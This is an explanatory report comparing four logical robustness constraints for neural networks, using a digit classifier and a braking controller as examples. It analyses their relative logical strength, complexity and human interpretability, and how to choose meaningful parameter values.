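# Logical complexity and human interpretability of robustness constraints for neural networks

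## What a robustness constraint says, and the claim that complexity costs interpretability

A robustness constraint is a logical formula that limits how much a neural network's output may change when its input changes slightly. Engineers write such formulas for networks that recognise images, warn aircraft of collisions or control machines, where a speck on a lens or a small sensor error should not produce a very different output. They use the formula to guide the network's training, then give both to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network satisfies the constraint on every input the constraint covers, or to find an input that violates it.

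*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four robustness constraints and argues that the most desirable one is also the one people will find hardest to interpret. The paper presents this as an instance of "a common trade-off between complexity of the constraint and its interpretability". If this is right, a designer who imposes a more demanding constraint on a network gets a guarantee that fewer people can check.

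### What a network computes, and how small changes break it

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) builds one from nodes that each perform a simple operation. One node turns x into 2x + 1, the next replaces any negative result with zero, and together they compute max(0, 2x + 1). Practical networks chain many such nodes. Training sets the constants from examples, since nobody has a definition of, say, a handwritten 7 to write down instead.

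This report mostly uses two example networks. The first is a digit classifier. Its input is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit, given as 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit, which add up to 1, and its answer is the digit with the highest probability. Researchers usually train and test such classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The second is a much smaller, invented braking controller. Its only input is the measured distance to an obstacle in metres, and its only output is the brake pressure as a percentage of the maximum.

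An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often one a person would hardly notice, that makes the network produce a wrong output. Albarghouthi credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing this weakness in 2014, and mentions a later experiment in which light vandalism to a stop sign could make a vehicle miss it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) still describes the problem as unresolved.

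Ruling out such changes requires deciding how small a change must be to count as small. Researchers usually do this with a ball of radius ε, which contains all inputs within distance ε of a given input. They must also choose how to measure distance. For images, they often use the largest change to any single pixel, so the ball of radius 0.1 around an image contains every image in which each pixel is within 0.1 of its original value. This ball is geometrically a cube, and some papers call it that. For the braking controller, the ball of radius half a metre around a reading of 20 metres is the interval from 19.5 to 20.5 metres.

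A test set cannot establish a claim about every input in a ball. If each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit can only stay the same or shift by 0.1 in one direction, there are already 2 to the power 784, or about 10²³⁶, possible images around a single original.

Sampling a few of the perturbed images can also mislead badly. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a digit network that labelled 99.30% of test images correctly, then tested whether its output changed by more than 0.05 when pixels changed by up to 0.3. The network stayed within the limit 85.64% of the time when they tested one random image from the ball around each test image, but only 0.49% of the time when an attack program searched each ball for the worst case. A pixel change of 0.3 is large and an output limit of 0.05 is tight, so these figures don't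 show how robust digit classifiers are in general. But the network and the constraint were the same in both measurements, so the gap comes from how the images were chosen.

So the claim needs a formula with "for every input" in it, and a verifier, a program that reasons about the whole ball at once. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the field's annual contest for verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A typical task consists of a digit classifier, one image, a value of ε and a time limit. The competition rules treat each specification as a description of a counterexample, such as an image in the ball to which the network gives a different label. The constraint holds if the verifier shows that no input fits the description, and fails if it finds one that does. The verifier may also run out of time or give up, which leaves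 the result unknown.

That last outcome is a real possibility because the problem is hard. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in guarantees, restates a result of Katz and colleagues that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from the zero-or-positive nodes described above. In practice, the running time of every known exact method can increase dramatically as the network grows. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. A successful proof covers only the ball it was written for, so a proof for one handwritten 7 does not cover the next one.

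### The four formulas

Casadio and colleagues define four constraints, where x̂ is the original input, x is any other input, f(x) is the network's output on x, and the double bars measure distance. ∀x means "for every x", and ⇒ means "if the part on the left is true, so is the part on the right". All four constraints begin with the same condition, that x is within distance ε of x̂, but they differ in what they require of the output.

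Classification robustness (CR):

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ arg max f(x) = y

Here y is the correct class, and "arg max" picks out the class with the highest score. The constraint means that the network still gives this image the right label however anyone alters it within the limit ε.

Strong classification robustness (SCR):

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x)_y ≥ η

The subscript y marks the score of the correct class. The constraint requires the network to give that class a probability of at least η however the image is altered within the limit ε. Casadio and colleagues take SCR from earlier work that set η at 0.52. The constraint exists because "arg max" jumps abruptly from one class to another, so training has no slope to follow, whereas a probability changes smoothly.

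Standard robustness (SR):

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

In words, the constraint is that any change to this input of at most ε changes the output by at most δ. For the braking controller, if ε is half a metre and δ is 5 percentage points, the brake pressure must stay within 5 points of its value at 20 metres while the reading is between 19.5 and 20.5 metres.

Lipschitz robustness (LR):

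∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖

Read aloud: within the limit ε, the output moves by at most L times as far as the input moved. If L is 10 percentage points per metre, an error of half a metre may shift the brake pressure by 5 points, the same as under SR, but an error of 10 centimetres may shift it by only 1 point. (This is why LR, with suitable parameters, implies SR.)

SR and LR apply to both the digit classifier and the braking controller. CR and SCR apply only to the classifier, because they require classes and the controller outputs a single quantity.

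Papers name these constraints inconsistently, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the name. Flinkow and colleagues call the SR formula "local robustness". In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues use the same term for a variant of CR in which every input in the ball must receive the label that the network gave the original input. A network that misreads a 7 as a 1 throughout the ball satisfies this variant but violates CR. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) uses the name ε-δ-robustness for SR.

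### The ratings and the argument behind them

Casadio and colleagues care whether logical constraints are interpretable because people often recommend training with them to make networks easier to explain, and that benefit depends on the constraints being understandable. A constraint's interpretability differs from a network's, since a person can understand exactly what a formula requires of inputs and outputs without knowing how the network's internal arithmetic satisfies it.

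Their summary of the four definitions includes these ratings:

| Constraint | Parameters | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| CR | ε | High |
| SCR | ε, η | Medium |
| SR | ε, δ | Medium |
| LR | ε, L | Low |

All four constraints share ε, the size of change that the network has to tolerate, which Casadio and colleagues consider relatively easy to interpret. CR has no other parameter, so it ranks as the most interpretable. SCR adds a minimum score for the correct class, and SR adds a limit on how much the output can change, so each gives the reader a second parameter to interpret.

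LR also has two parameters, but it ranks below SR because L is hard to interpret. To interpret L, a reader needs a notion of distance between inputs and another between outputs, and then has to relate the two. Casadio and colleagues write that in most domains no such relationship exists. In their example, the digit classifier, a distance between two images is crude but intelligible, and so is a distance between two sets of ten probabilities. But if L is 2, the probabilities can move at most twice as far as the pixels did, and it is not obvious that anyone has an intuition for what that means.

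These ratings are the authors' own judgement. They did not show the formulas to any readers, and they did not define a scale that gives "medium" a definite meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for papers claiming that people can interpret rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing behaviour over time. They found 25 such papers from 2012 to 2022, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors. The four formulas above are not written in temporal logic, but the habit of asserting interpretability without testing it looks the same.

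The argument is untested, but the part about L seems right for digits. It is weaker as a claim about LR in general. For the braking controller, L has a unit, percentage points of brake pressure per metre, and a brake engineer could say whether 10 is too many. Casadio and colleagues allow for such cases by writing "most domains". Flinkow and colleagues (Casadio among them) later pointed out that sensor readings, unlike pixels, have a well-defined physical meaning. But L can still be hard to interpret when the inputs are physical quantities. Flinkow and colleagues imposed LR on the controller of a small gliding drone with six inputs, including velocities, a pitch angle and positions, and again few people could picture a single distance over all six.

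The counting part of the argument is cruder. It rates SCR and SR the same because each adds one number to CR. But for the digit classifier, SCR seems easier to understand. "The probability of a 7 stays above 52%" describes one familiar quantity, while a reader of "the ten probabilities move by at most 0.05" also needs to know how to measure the movement of ten numbers at once. The study gives no way to tell whether readers would agree.

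### Understanding a constraint, and who has to

Part of the difficulty is that "interpretable" covers several abilities. A reader may be able to parse the formula, which means saying what each symbol stands for and reading the whole aloud, but still be unable to predict its consequences, which means telling whether the constraint permits a particular case. Someone who can do both may still be unable to judge whether the constraint is the requirement people actually want the network to meet.

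LR shows that a reader can parse a formula correctly and still mispredict what it allows. A brake engineer who reads it as "at most 10 points per metre" will expect smooth braking throughout the half-metre ball. Say the brake pressure at the centre of the ball, 20 metres, is 40%. The formula then permits anything from 36% to 44% at 20.4 metres, and anything from 35% to 45% at 20.5 metres. The pressure could therefore drop from 44% to 35% between those two points, a fall of 9 points over 10 centimetres. This is possible because the formula compares each reading only with the one at the centre. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines a Lipschitz property that compares every pair of inputs in a region, and with the same L it would cap that drop at 1 point. The two definitions look nearly identical, and a reader could recite either without noticing the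 difference.

The little testing that exists suggests that people are less accurate when they have to do more than understand the symbols. Siu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer in which students in a formal specification course read specifications in a notation called Z. The students were right 89% of the time about the symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about operations that the specification left incomplete. These percentages will not carry over to neural networks, because the students were being taught the subject and the specifications described software. I expect accuracy to drop in a similar way, at least for readers with less training.

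Judging whether the requirement is right takes knowledge that is not in the formula. Afzal and colleagues ran a leading verifier on digit classifiers and examined the counterexamples it found. In one, the network labelled an altered 0 as a 6. This violates the formula, but the altered image also looks like a 6, and a person who knows digits may see no error. For one network, with ε at 0.03, they checked all 695 counterexamples by hand. Their counts imply that 79 of these, about 11%, were not real mistakes (the paper's text gives 12.86%, which does not match the counts). The constraint they tested is the close relative of CR, from the most readable end of the table, yet people cannot tell from reading it that its requirement is wrong around some images.

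Siu and colleagues also ask which humans a claim of interpretability is about. For the braking controller, it could be about at least four groups. The engineer who writes the constraint and trains the network has to parse the formula exactly, and also has to predict what it permits to notice the 9-point drop. An auditor checks the engineer's claim from outside and mostly needs to find what the constraint leaves out, such as every distance beyond the half-metre ball.

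The domain expert, here someone who knows brakes and road surfaces, may never have seen the symbol ∀ but is the only one of the four who can judge whether 5 percentage points is a harmless variation. Albarghouthi makes the same point about aircraft collision avoidance, where it takes an expert to write good properties and even the expert may miss cases. Like some other researchers, he thinks specification is harder than verification.

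The people affected (the driver or the pedestrian in front of the car) will not read any of the four formulas. They can use a sentence such as "if the distance sensor is wrong by up to half a metre, the brake pressure changes by no more than 5 percentage points", together with some reason to believe that it follows from what the verifier proved.

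## Comparing constraints by logical strength and by complexity

The claimed trade-off relies on ranking constraints by logical strength and by logical complexity. Constraint A is stronger than constraint B if every network that satisfies A also satisfies B, but not the reverse. A constraint is more complex if its formula has more structure, such as quantifiers ("for every x"), parameters, network evaluations, nesting and length. If stronger guarantees are harder to understand because their formulas are more complex, the two rankings should roughly agree.

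### Lipschitz and standard robustness

LR with parameters ε and L, or LR(ε, L) for short, implies SR(ε, εL). The distance from x̂ to any input x in the ball is at most ε, so LR's limit on the output is at most Lε:

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ ≤ Lε

For the braking controller, LR(0.5, 10) implies SR(0.5, 5), because 0.5 × 10 = 5. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* uses the same multiplication to turn a Lipschitz limit into an interval of possible outputs.

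LR implies SR only when their parameters match. LR(0.5, 100) lets the brake pressure move by 50 points at the edge of the ball, so it does not imply SR(0.5, 5). Casadio and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and both δ and L to 10 in their experiments. Their LR therefore implied SR with δ at 1, a limit ten times tighter than the one in the SR they compared it with. Some of the difference they measured between the two constraints may come from these parameter values rather than from the form of the formulas.

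The converse fails for a fixed L. Suppose a controller applies 40% brake pressure at 20 metres or more, raises it steadily to 44% as the distance falls to 19.9 metres, and then holds it there. A network with two zero-or-positive nodes (ReLU nodes, in the field's terminology) can compute this, where d is the distance:

f(d) = 40 + 40 max(0, 20 − d) − 40 max(0, 19.9 − d)

The pressure never changes by more than 4 points within the half-metre ball, so the controller satisfies SR(0.5, 5). But the pressure changes by 4 points over the first 10 centimetres, where LR(0.5, 10) allows only 1. LR also limits the change at every smaller distance, so LR(ε, L) is equivalent to requiring SR(r, rL) for every radius r up to ε.

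Casadio and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that some networks satisfy SR but do not satisfy LR for any L. They argue that, whatever L is, the Lipschitz inequality fails when x is close enough to x̂. This is true for some functions, such as a brake pressure of 40 + 5√(2t), where t is how far the reading is from 20 metres. Within half a metre the pressure rises by at most 5 points, so SR(0.5, 5) holds. But the curve is infinitely steep at t = 0, and the inequality fails whenever t is positive and below 50/L². If L is 1,000, it fails for any reading within 0.05 mm of 20 metres, other than 20 metres itself.

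A ReLU network with finite weights cannot compute such a curve. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero. If we measure distance as the largest change in any one number, multiplying by the weights scales a distance by at most a fixed factor, the largest sum of absolute weights going into a single node. Adding constants doesn't change distances, and replacing negative numbers with zero never increases them. The product of all the layers' factors is therefore a valid L for the whole network. For the two-node controller, the factors are 1 and 80, so L = 80 works, although the steepest slope is 40.

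The usual final steps do not change this. Softmax, which turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities, has a bounded slope. So does the clamp that Casadio and colleagues put at the end of their test networks, which limits scores to between −100 and 100. Every network they tested therefore satisfies LR for some L, although that L may be far too large to be useful. Requiring LR "for some L" without choosing a value does not constrain a ReLU network.

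### The two classification constraints

SCR implies CR if the outputs are probabilities and η is above 0.5. If the network gives an image of a 7 a probability of at least 0.52 of being a 7 throughout the ball, the other nine digits share at most 0.48, so none can be more probable. The converse is false, because a network that gives 0.40 to 7, 0.35 to 9 and spreads the rest over the other digits classifies the image correctly but falls short of 0.52.

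When η is 0.5 or less, SCR no longer implies CR, and Casadio and colleagues advise against such values. With η at 0.4, for example, a network could give an image of a 7 a 42% probability of being a 7 and a 45% probability of being a 1, which satisfies SCR but violates CR. With ten classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.1, so if η is 0.1 or less, CR implies SCR, and "strong" classification robustness is the weaker constraint.

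The argument that SCR implies CR assumes that the outputs are probabilities, which is easy to overlook. Casadio and colleagues clamped the outputs because their verifier, Marabou, could not handle softmax, but they kept η at 0.52. Clamped scores need not add up to 1, so SCR does not imply CR for these networks. For example, an image of a 7 can score 0.52 for 7 but 3 for 1, and be misclassified as a 1.

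### Standard against classification robustness

Neither SR nor CR implies the other. Casadio and colleagues show this with two hypothetical images of a 7, a clear one that the network classifies as a 7 with 85% probability and an untidy one that it classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. The table shows four possible effects of a small change to the image. Here δ is 0.05, output distance is the largest change in any one probability, and no other change within the ball is assumed to have a worse effect.

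| Probability of 7 | Network's answer | CR | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 83% | Stays 7 | Holds | Holds |
| 85% to 45% | Becomes 9 | Fails | Fails |
| 51% to 91% | Stays 7 | Holds | Fails |
| 51% to 49% | Becomes 9 | Fails | Holds |

Casadio and colleagues think SR gives the right result in both disputed cases, because a small change to an image should not make a hesitant network confident, and a drop of 2 points on an ambiguous digit is harmless. Whether SR is right depends on how the output is used. If a mail-sorting machine acts only on the predicted digit, the drop from 51% to 49% sends a letter to the wrong town, while the jump to 91% makes no difference.

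The constraints also have different reference points. CR compares the network's answer with the correct class, while SR and LR compare the network's output with its own output on the original image. A network that is certain every image is a 3 satisfies SR with δ = 0 and LR with L = 0, yet violates CR around every 7. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, have separate words for this. They call a classifier "robust" at an input if its answer stays the same throughout the ball, and "astute" if that answer is also correct. CR requires astuteness. (SR or LR can still protect a correct answer if the network starts with a large enough margin, the gap between its two highest scores.)

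A high η connects SCR to SR, so Casadio and colleagues' conclusion that SR and LR are unrelated to CR and SCR is too strong. If the network gives 7 a probability of at least 0.95 throughout the ball, that probability can vary only between 0.95 and 1, and every other digit's only between 0 and 0.05, so no probability can change by more than 0.05. In general, SCR(ε, η) implies SR(ε, 1 − η) when output distance is measured as the largest change in any one probability. At the usual η of 0.52, this limit is 0.48, which is too loose to be much use.

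The implications below are the full set for a digit classifier with ten probabilities, using the same ε throughout and excluding extreme settings such as δ = 0 or η = 1.

| A network that satisfies | also satisfies CR | also satisfies SCR | also satisfies SR | also satisfies LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | – | if η ≤ 0.1 | if δ ≥ 0.9 | no |
| SCR | if η > 0.5 | – | if δ ≥ 1 − η | no |
| SR | no | no | – | no |
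| LR | no | no | if δ ≥ εL | – |

Casadio and colleagues call LR the most desirable constraint. It is stronger than SR but implies neither CR nor SCR, so it is not the strongest of the four.

### How classification robustness can contradict itself

A network can always satisfy CR around a single image, if only by giving every image the same label. But CR around several images at once can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two images, labelled 1 and 7, are 0.15 apart. The image halfway between them is 0.075 from each, so it lies in both balls. CR around the first image requires the network to label it 1, and CR around the second requires 7, so no network can satisfy both. The same conflict can occur whenever two differently labelled images are no more than 2ε apart, and it also affects SCR with η above 0.5.

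A network can satisfy SR here. Its output on the halfway image must be within δ of its outputs on both originals, so they can differ from each other by at most 2δ. If δ is 0.05, the network could give the first image 52% for 1 and 48% for 7, and the second image the reverse. It would classify both images correctly, but it could not be confident about either.

Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding CR and SCR because of these contradictions, though they expect most classification datasets to be free of them. Yang and colleagues measured how close differently labelled images get in four image datasets. The closest such pair in MNIST's training set is 0.737 apart and the typical ε is 0.1, so the balls would not touch until their radius reached about 0.36. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the closest pair is 0.212 apart and the typical ε is 0.031.

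SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, contains an image that appears more than once with different labels. The copies are at distance zero, so the CR constraints on them contradict each other at any ε. After Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images (the duplicates and a very noisy one), the closest pair with different labels was 0.094 apart, about three times the typical ε.

They also prove that enough separation guarantees a solution. Suppose differently labelled examples are always at least 2r apart. A classifier can then divide the distance from the input to each class's nearest example by r and choose the class with the smallest result. On a training image of a 7, the result for 7 is 0 and the other results are at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each result by less than 1, so the answer is still 7. Each result also changes by at most 1/r times the distance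 moved, so this function satisfies LR too. For digits with r = 0.1, CR and LR with L = 10 are therefore compatible around every training image, although the proof doesn't show that ordinary training will find such a function.

In data other than images, examples with different labels can be almost identical. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) finds such examples in five of 13 datasets, mostly where the features had been converted to yes-or-no values. In the worst case, separating the classes would mean removing 32% of the examples. The advice to avoid CR makes sense for data like that, but it seems unnecessary for digits at the usual ε. A designer can tell which case applies by computing the smallest distance between differently labelled examples.

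### Counting the structure of the formulas

The next table counts several kinds of structure in the four constraints, again for a digit classifier.

| Constraint | Parameters | Quantified inputs | Network evaluations | Output comparisons when unfolded | Relates two distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | No |
| SCR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| SR | 2 | 1 | 2 (1 fixed) | 20 | No |
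| LR | 2 | 1 | 2 (1 fixed) | 20 | Yes |

The "arg max" in CR stands for nine comparisons, since the score for 7 must exceed the score for each of the other digits. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) writes it out this way for verifiers. SR has 20 comparisons because each of the ten probabilities has one limit on how far it may rise and another on how far it may fall. For the braking controller, which has a single output, SR and LR each need only two.

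SR and LR have the same number of parameters, and all their other counts are equal, so the counts cannot explain why Casadio and colleagues rate LR as harder to interpret. The two constraints differ only in the last column, which matches the study's own explanation. LR relates the two distances to each other, whereas SR compares each with its own fixed number.

This difference also matters to verifiers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains that they typically take a condition on the input followed by a condition on the output. SR fits this form because f(x̂) is the output on a known image, so an engineer can compute it beforehand and treat it as a constant. LR does not fit directly because its limit on the output changes with the input. Afzal and colleagues avoid this problem with a constraint they call smoothness, which they present as a simplified Lipschitz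 constraint. It allows the probability of one class to change by at most a fixed amount, so its formula is that of SR for a single output.

The counts also rank SCR as simpler than CR, since SCR is the shortest of the four constraints when unfolded, but the study rates CR as easier to interpret. A plausible reason is that people don't unfold "arg max". Readers understand "the highest score" as one familiar idea, even though a verifier has to make nine comparisons to check it, whereas η is another number they have to judge. A constraint's complexity therefore depends partly on which ideas the reader already knows.

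### Stronger constraints that are no longer

Within each group, the stronger constraint has the lower rating. These two comparisons support the trade-off, but others that go against it are easy to find.

Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 makes CR stronger, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, but it only changes a number in the formula. Lowering δ or L, or raising η, also strengthens a constraint without lengthening it. An extreme case is the constraint that the output never changes:

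∀x, x′: f(x) = f(x′)

This constraint has no parameters and is easy to understand. It implies SR and LR for every choice of their parameters. But it is useless, because a braking controller that satisfies it applies the same pressure at 2 metres as at 200.

Even the order of the quantifiers can matter more than the length. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* defines local robustness in a region with a formula that amounts to this:

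∀x ∃l ∀j: f(x)_l ≥ f(x)_j

Here ∃l means "there is a class l". Read literally, the formula means that every input has some class whose score is at least as high as all the others, which is true of every network. The survey's explanation in words describes the intended constraint, which begins ∃l ∀x and requires the same class to score highest on every input in the region. This constraint is demanding, although its formula contains the same symbols.

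Global robustness also gains its strength from a small change. A local proof covers only the ball around x̂, and Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that researchers have no principled way to choose x̂. Global robustness replaces x̂ with a second quantified input:

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ arg max f(x) = arg max f(x′)

The global robustness formula is hardly longer, but it is so strong that no useful digit classifier can satisfy it. No pixel differs by more than 1 between an image of a 1 and an image of a 7, so ten equal steps of at most 0.1 per pixel lead from one image to the other. If ε is 0.1, the network must keep the same label at every step, so it must give both images the same label. The argument works for any two images, so a globally robust network must give every image the same label.

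Global versions of SR and LR avoid this problem because small permitted changes can add up. If the brake pressure may change by 5 percentage points for every half metre, it can still go from 0 to 100% over 10 metres. Casadio and colleagues therefore list SR and LR as desirable everywhere, and CR and SCR as not.

Global constraints are harder to verify than their length suggests. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) classify them as hyperproperties, which relate two runs of the same network. One of the two outputs is a known constant in SR, but both vary in a global constraint, so their verifier works on two copies of the network side by side.

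### Exceptions that weaken and lengthen a constraint

Length can also come from making a constraint weaker. Adding a requirement with "and" strengthens a constraint, while adding an exception with "or" weakens it, and both make the formula longer. Afzal and colleagues add an exception to local robustness and call the result relaxed robustness:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ (conf f(x) < τ or arg max f(x) = arg max f(x̂))

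Here conf f(x) is the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer, and τ is a threshold. The relaxed constraint allows the network's answer to change as long as the new answer has a confidence below τ. In one example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a horse with 86% confidence, but a small change to the image turns the answer into "deer" with 24% confidence. This counterexample makes the network fail the ordinary constraint. The network passes the relaxed constraint with τ at 80%, because it has no counterexample with confidence above 80%.

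Every network that satisfies the ordinary constraint also satisfies the relaxed one, so the relaxed constraint is logically weaker, even though its formula is longer. Most verifiers cannot work with softmax directly, so Afzal and colleagues replace "confidence below τ" with a condition on the gap between the two highest raw scores. Written out in full for ten classes, their formula has 99 comparisons, while the ordinary constraint has 9.

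The replacement is also slightly stricter than the original. With τ at 80%, the highest score must lead the next highest by less than about 1.39. Any answer with a lead that small has a confidence below 80%, but an answer with a larger lead may also be below 80% if the other classes share the remaining probability. The verifier could therefore report a counterexample that satisfies the original formula, with a confidence as low as 31% in the worst case. No such errors appeared in the experiments.

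Some constraints add both a requirement and an exception to ordinary local robustness. Strong robustness, as defined by Afzal and colleagues, requires the network's answer to stay the same and its confidence to stay above one threshold, except when its confidence on the original image was below another. This rules out a case that ordinary local robustness allows, in which a photograph of a ship keeps its label while the confidence falls from 96% to 22%. It also allows the answer to change when confidence on the original was low, which ordinary local robustness rules out, so neither constraint is stronger in general, despite the name "strong robustness".

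Exceptions can also make global robustness achievable. Athavale and colleagues apply it only where the network is confident:

∀x, x′: (‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf f(x) > κ) ⇒ arg max f(x) = arg max f(x′)

If κ is 0.9, any image that the network labels with more than 90% confidence must keep its label under every change of up to ε. The network can still switch its answer somewhere between a 1 and a 7, but its confidence must be 90% or lower within ε of the switch. This constraint has a longer formula than plain global robustness but is logically weaker. It is neither stronger nor weaker than local robustness for one image, because it covers confident answers on untested images but does not protect an image on which the network is only 80% confident.

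Other researchers define the exception differently. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) uses the gap between a class's score and the highest other score, and looks for the smallest gap above which the network is globally robust. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) gives the classifier an extra answer, ⊥, for inputs on which it cannot guarantee robustness. Two nearby inputs must then get the same answer unless at least one gets ⊥. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) calls this property intuitive, but objects that it cannot be used to check existing classifiers, which have no ⊥ answer.

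Each of these constraints has an exception that can make it trivial to satisfy. A network that is never more than 90% confident satisfies the confidence-based version with κ = 0.9, whatever its answers are. A classifier that always answers ⊥ satisfies the version with the extra answer. Even a reader who fully understands the formula can't tell how much it guarantees without knowing how often the exception applies.

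Probabilistic robustness allows exceptions without specifying which inputs they are. Mangal and colleagues argue that outside hostile settings it is unnecessary to rule out failures on inputs that almost never occur. With the symbols changed to match the other constraints, their formula is:

Pr( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − p, with x and x′ drawn from D

Pr means "the probability that", p is the allowed share of failures, and D is the distribution of inputs the network will receive. If p is 0.01, a pair of inputs drawn at random from D and no more than ε apart must satisfy the Lipschitz limit at least 99% of the time. The global version of LR, which applies the limit to every pair of inputs within ε of each other, implies this for any D and any p. The probabilistic constraint is therefore weaker, but it adds p and D to the formula.

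D is also much harder to interpret than a number such as ε. An engineer could estimate D for the braking controller from recorded distances in traffic, but nobody can write down the distribution of handwritten digits. Two digits drawn independently will also rarely be within 0.1 of each other in every pixel, so the constraint would apply to very few pairs. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, but the 99% then applies to inputs from that distribution, which may be quite different from the network's actual inputs.

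## Choosing parameter values that mean something

Casadio and colleagues used the same parameter values (ε = 0.1, δ = 10, η = 0.52 and L = 10) for images of clothes and images of traffic signs. Whether these values make sense in a new constraint depends on their units, and on what the designer knows about the inputs and about how people or machines will use the output.

| Parameter | Unit for the digit classifier | Unit for the braking controller | What the designer has to know |
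|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Pixel brightness, where 1 is the step from black to white | Metres | Which input changes occur, and how large they can get before the right output changes |
| δ | Probability | Percentage points of brake pressure | How much variation in the output is harmless |
| η | Probability | Not applicable | What happens to an answer with a lower probability |
| L | Probability per unit of pixel brightness | Percentage points per metre | How fast the output should change with the input |

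### Is ε easy to understand?

The original ratings assume that ε has a meaning people can interpret. This is true for the braking controller, where ε is the largest error the distance sensor makes, which an engineer can measure. ε becomes harder to interpret when engineers rescale the inputs to run from 0 to 1, as they often do for training. If 1 stands for 200 metres, an error of half a metre becomes 0.0025, and an ε of 0.1 copied from an image benchmark allows the sensor to be wrong by 20 metres.

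For images, an ε of 0.1 is easy to describe: every pixel may change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. But the designer wants all the images in the ball to show the same thing, and can't tell from this description whether they do. Researchers often haven't checked. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu et al., 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured changes with standard pixel distances. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, about a fifth assumed without evidence that the distance matched human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

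A ball can leave out images that look the same to people. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes small colour photographs that look almost unchanged after a slight shift or rotation, even though at least 3,010 of their 3,072 numbers have changed, at least one of them by 0.87 or more. A proof with ε = 0.1 doesn't cover changes like these.

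A ball can also contain images that look different. Sharif and colleagues tested this by asking 399 people recruited online to label 25 images each, choosing from ten options. One group saw original images, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

| Distance measure | Images | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
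|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels changed, under 5% on average | Digits (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Euclidean distance of 6 | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Largest change in any number, 0.1 | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digit images by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. That was enough for nearly everyone to see a different digit.

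The last row uses the same kind of ball and the same ε, 0.1, as the digit classifier. This is about three times the typical ε for CIFAR-10, and Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might be impossible to exploit in this way. So the experiment shows that a value commonly used for digits is too large for small photographs, but not that every pixel ball is misleading.

### When the ball contains another digit

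Even for digits, ε can be too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes that stay within ε but alter the digit people see. Their program took an image, found the most similar training image of a different digit (after trying small shifts and rotations), and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people gave the image the same new label.

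At ε = 0.3, 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

The next network tested had a proof that it classified at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 images for that ε, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but CR requires the original label throughout the ball, and some images in the ball no longer showed the original digit.

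Measuring the distance between differently labelled examples does not catch this problem. An ε of 0.3 easily passes that check on MNIST, but the check covers only images in the dataset, whose digits are centred and straightened. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite supply of such digits might not include their altered images. A designer therefore also has to show people altered images at the proposed ε, including some that a person or program has deliberately made misleading. The tests with people used 0.3 and 0.4, so they don't show whether 0.1 is safe for digits.

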